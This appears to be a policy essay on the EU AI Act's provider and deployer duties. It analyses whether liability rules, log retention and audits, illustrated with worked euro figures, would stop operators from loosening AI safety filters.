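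The law set out in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe how people should oversee the system and how to collect its logs. The article does not mention thresholds, but a looser threshold is clearly a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy, so a provider that left it out of the instructions would have a weak defence.

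The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that assigned a hiring tool's alerts to an untrained assistant with no power to stop the tool would therefore be in breach, even if every software setting were correct.

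The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can also take on the provider's duties. The deployer may put its own name on a high-risk system, change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, or make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

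It is not yet clear when a changed setting counts as substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer whose staff lower the cut-off score for shortlisting job applicants through the vendor's settings page. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code stays the same. Schnurr includes reconfigured filters and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance, and asks for official lists of examples. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

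Responsibility depends partly on the provider's own assessment, which determines which changes count as foreseen. Customers who move a slider remain deployers if the provider assessed its full range, but may become providers of a new system if the provider assessed only the default. A provider could therefore offer a setting and leave customers with the legal risk of using it. The guidelines could prevent this by requiring providers to assess every setting they offer or mark clearly where the assessed range ends.

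The original provider still has to help when another company takes over its duties. It must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where these are relevant. The Digital Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. However, a provider is exempt if it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban and builds a hiring tool would take on all the provider's duties but have very little of the provider's knowledge. That is fair to the original provider, but job applicants would bear much of the risk.

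Many older systems will be exempt from these duties. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and suppliers may keep selling units of the same type and model. A retailer could buy an unchanged 2026 hiring tool in 2029 without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies the cost of reassessing old products, but it also gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design when a safer one is available.

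The ban on non-consensual intimate images, which applies from 2 December 2026, puts more of the burden on providers. They may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images unless it has reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the images, including by getting around its safeguards. If a company's staff carelessly turn off a filter in a photo editor and produce such an image by accident, the company does not break the ban as a deployer. This rule protects honest users from punishment for accidents, but gives operators little reason to check their settings.

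### Would liability or audits stop operators from loosening filters?

Customers complain at once when a filter blocks their harmless messages, but harm that the filter misses may happen weeks later, to someone who has never heard of the operator. Suppose the furniture shop's filter blocks 1,000 harmless messages a month and 50 customers complain. After the shop loosens it, the filter blocks only 100 harmless messages and five customers complain, but harmful answers rise from five to 40. If nobody reports those answers, the manager sees only that complaints have fallen by 90%, so the change looks like a success even to a manager who cares about safety.

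Making the shop pay for harm would help only if victims could connect the harm to the shop. Say the looser filter earns the shop €1,000 a month and causes €4,000 of extra harm to other people. If victims can prove one tenth of that harm, the shop pays €400 on average and is still €600 better off each month. Loosening the filter stays profitable until victims can recover a quarter of the harm. Courts could award several times the actual loss to make up for unproven cases, but a small company can go bankrupt before paying for a serious one.

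Proving such a case would also require knowing how the filter was set at the time. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. If a victim came forward after eight months, the logs might be gone. Liability would therefore work better with a permanent history of settings, which takes up far less space than conversation logs and contains much less private information.

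Liability for missed harm can lead operators to make safeguards too strict. A hospital that could lose a lawsuit over one dangerous answer, but faces no penalty when its filter blocks a hundred useful ones, has a good reason to block too much. Patients would get slower or worse treatment as a result, and few could prove that a blocked message was the cause.

Audits can find a badly set safeguard before anyone gets hurt. Their effect depends heavily on how often they happen. The shop gains €12,000 a year from its looser filter. If an auditor visits one shop in 20 each year and always finds the fault, the fine has to be at least €240,000 to offset that gain on average. If automatic test requests have a 90% chance of finding the fault each year, a fine of about €13,300 is enough. Frequent checks are also fairer than huge fines, because they catch honest mistakes early, when the shop can fix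 them in minutes.

An audit can also examine the wrong thing. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that the AI Act's duties for deployers are mostly procedural, such as keeping records and assigning oversight, and do not test whether an organisation has the incentives or capacity to use a system responsibly. This criticism is slightly too broad, because Article 26 does require competent and supported staff. But an operator could fully document a reviewer's training and still send that person ten times more alerts than they can handle. A survey cited in *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* found that about half of AI-governance professionals work in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They may be good at checking documents but still need technical help to find a disconnected filter.

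A useful audit would send both harmful and harmless requests through the running product without warning the operator. For a small operator, the provider could run these tests automatically and include the cost in its price. Since the provider has a reason to keep its customers happy, an independent auditor should check a sample of the results.
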